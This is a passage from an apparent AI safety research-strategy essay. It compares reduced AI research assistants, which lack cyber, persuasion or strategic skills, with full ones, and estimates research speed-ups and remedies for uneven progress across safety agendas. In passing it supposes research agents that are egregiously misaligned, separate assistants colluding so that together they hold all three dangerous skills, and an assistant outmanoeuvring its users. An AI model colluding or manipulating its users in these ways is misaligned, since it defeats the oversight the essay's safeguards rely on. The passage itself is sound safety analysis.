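The proposal also requires agents that are not "egregiously misaligned" at the start and don't become so as their research grows more complex. A developer who could confirm this would have much less reason to remove the skills, although customers might still misuse them. Without that confirmation, the developer shouldn't rely on the agents' conclusions, whichever skills they have. Clymer's proposal is therefore mostly an argument for eventually using full assistants.

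A comment on his post makes a better case for reduced assistants. The commenter points out that AI can speed up research without matching people at everything, but it would need to match them before they could defer to its conclusions. The commenter thinks AI systems that could do week-long machine-learning tasks but had no interesting ideas might speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough.

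Another commenter objected that more than 90% of the work would have to consist of such tasks. The speed-up formula roughly supports this. If the assistant does its share ten times as fast, a fivefold speed-up is possible only if people do no more than 11% of the work themselves. Some experiments on models might meet that condition, but a test like The Last Ones would not, because we estimate that people would still do 40% of the work.

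### What could correct the tilt

The table uses the three-agenda model to compare remedies roughly. It assumes that safety needs all three agendas equally, which is when the tilt matters most.

| Remedy | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Move people, who work as fast as those already there | 2.6 |
| Move people, who work half as fast as those already there | 2.2 |
| Hire 73% more people in the slow agenda | 2.7 |
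| Give the slow agenda full assistants | 2.2 |
| Give it full assistants and move people with no loss of pace | 3.1 |

Moving researchers between agendas is harder than it looks. An interpretability researcher can't learn to design a simulated company network in a few weeks, and may work at less than half the normal pace for the first year. Moves to more similar work would lose less time. Someone who labels features could start auditing models that manipulate people, and someone who writes proofs could work on the specifications.

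Expanding the slow agenda with new money avoids taking people from the fast ones. In the model, adding 73% more people to the slow agenda makes the whole field 24% larger. Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders should support different work from the companies. They say interactions between AI systems, deliberately misaligned test models, and safety by design may progress slowly without such support. They based this list on what companies have reasons to fund, so it includes formal proofs, which reduced assistants would speed up anyway. Funders who want to correct the tilt should prioritize threat modelling and governance.

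Funders would also have to change how they judge results. With reduced assistants, the fast agenda in the model produces more than four times as much per researcher as the slow one, so a funder who rewarded papers per pound would send money to the fast agenda, which needs it least.

Giving vetted researchers access to full models deals with the cause of the delay, since the assistant can do some of the work again. This is most practical for threat modelling, because companies already run such schemes for cyber skill. But it brings the dangerous skills back into laboratories that also study dangerous models, and a company or government can withdraw access suddenly. Governance researchers would need a similar scheme for strategic skill, and it is hard to say which uses a vetting team should forbid.

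A laboratory could instead use several assistants that lack different skills. One with cyber skill but no persuasion skill could design a simulated attack, and another with persuasion skill but no cyber skill could write scenarios for fraud tests. We estimated that people would keep 40% of the work on a test like The Last Ones with a reduced assistant and 20% with a full one. Suppose that work needing only one of the removed skills at a time makes up 12 percentage points of that difference. Separate assistants would then lower people's share from 40% to 28% and raise the speed-up from 2.2 to 2.8, compared with 3.6 for a full assistant. People would still have to design attacks that combine skills, such as one that starts by deceiving an employee and continues through the company's computers.

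Bengio and colleagues' worry about collusion applies here, because if each assistant lacked a different one of the three skills, any two of them would have all three between them. Giving each assistant only one skill and having a person pass work between them would be safer, though it would use up some of the time saved. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement. It would help governance research least, because that field mainly lacks strategic skill, and an assistant with that skill could still try to outmanoeuvre its users. Governance research would probably benefit more from additional researchers than from another kind of assistant.
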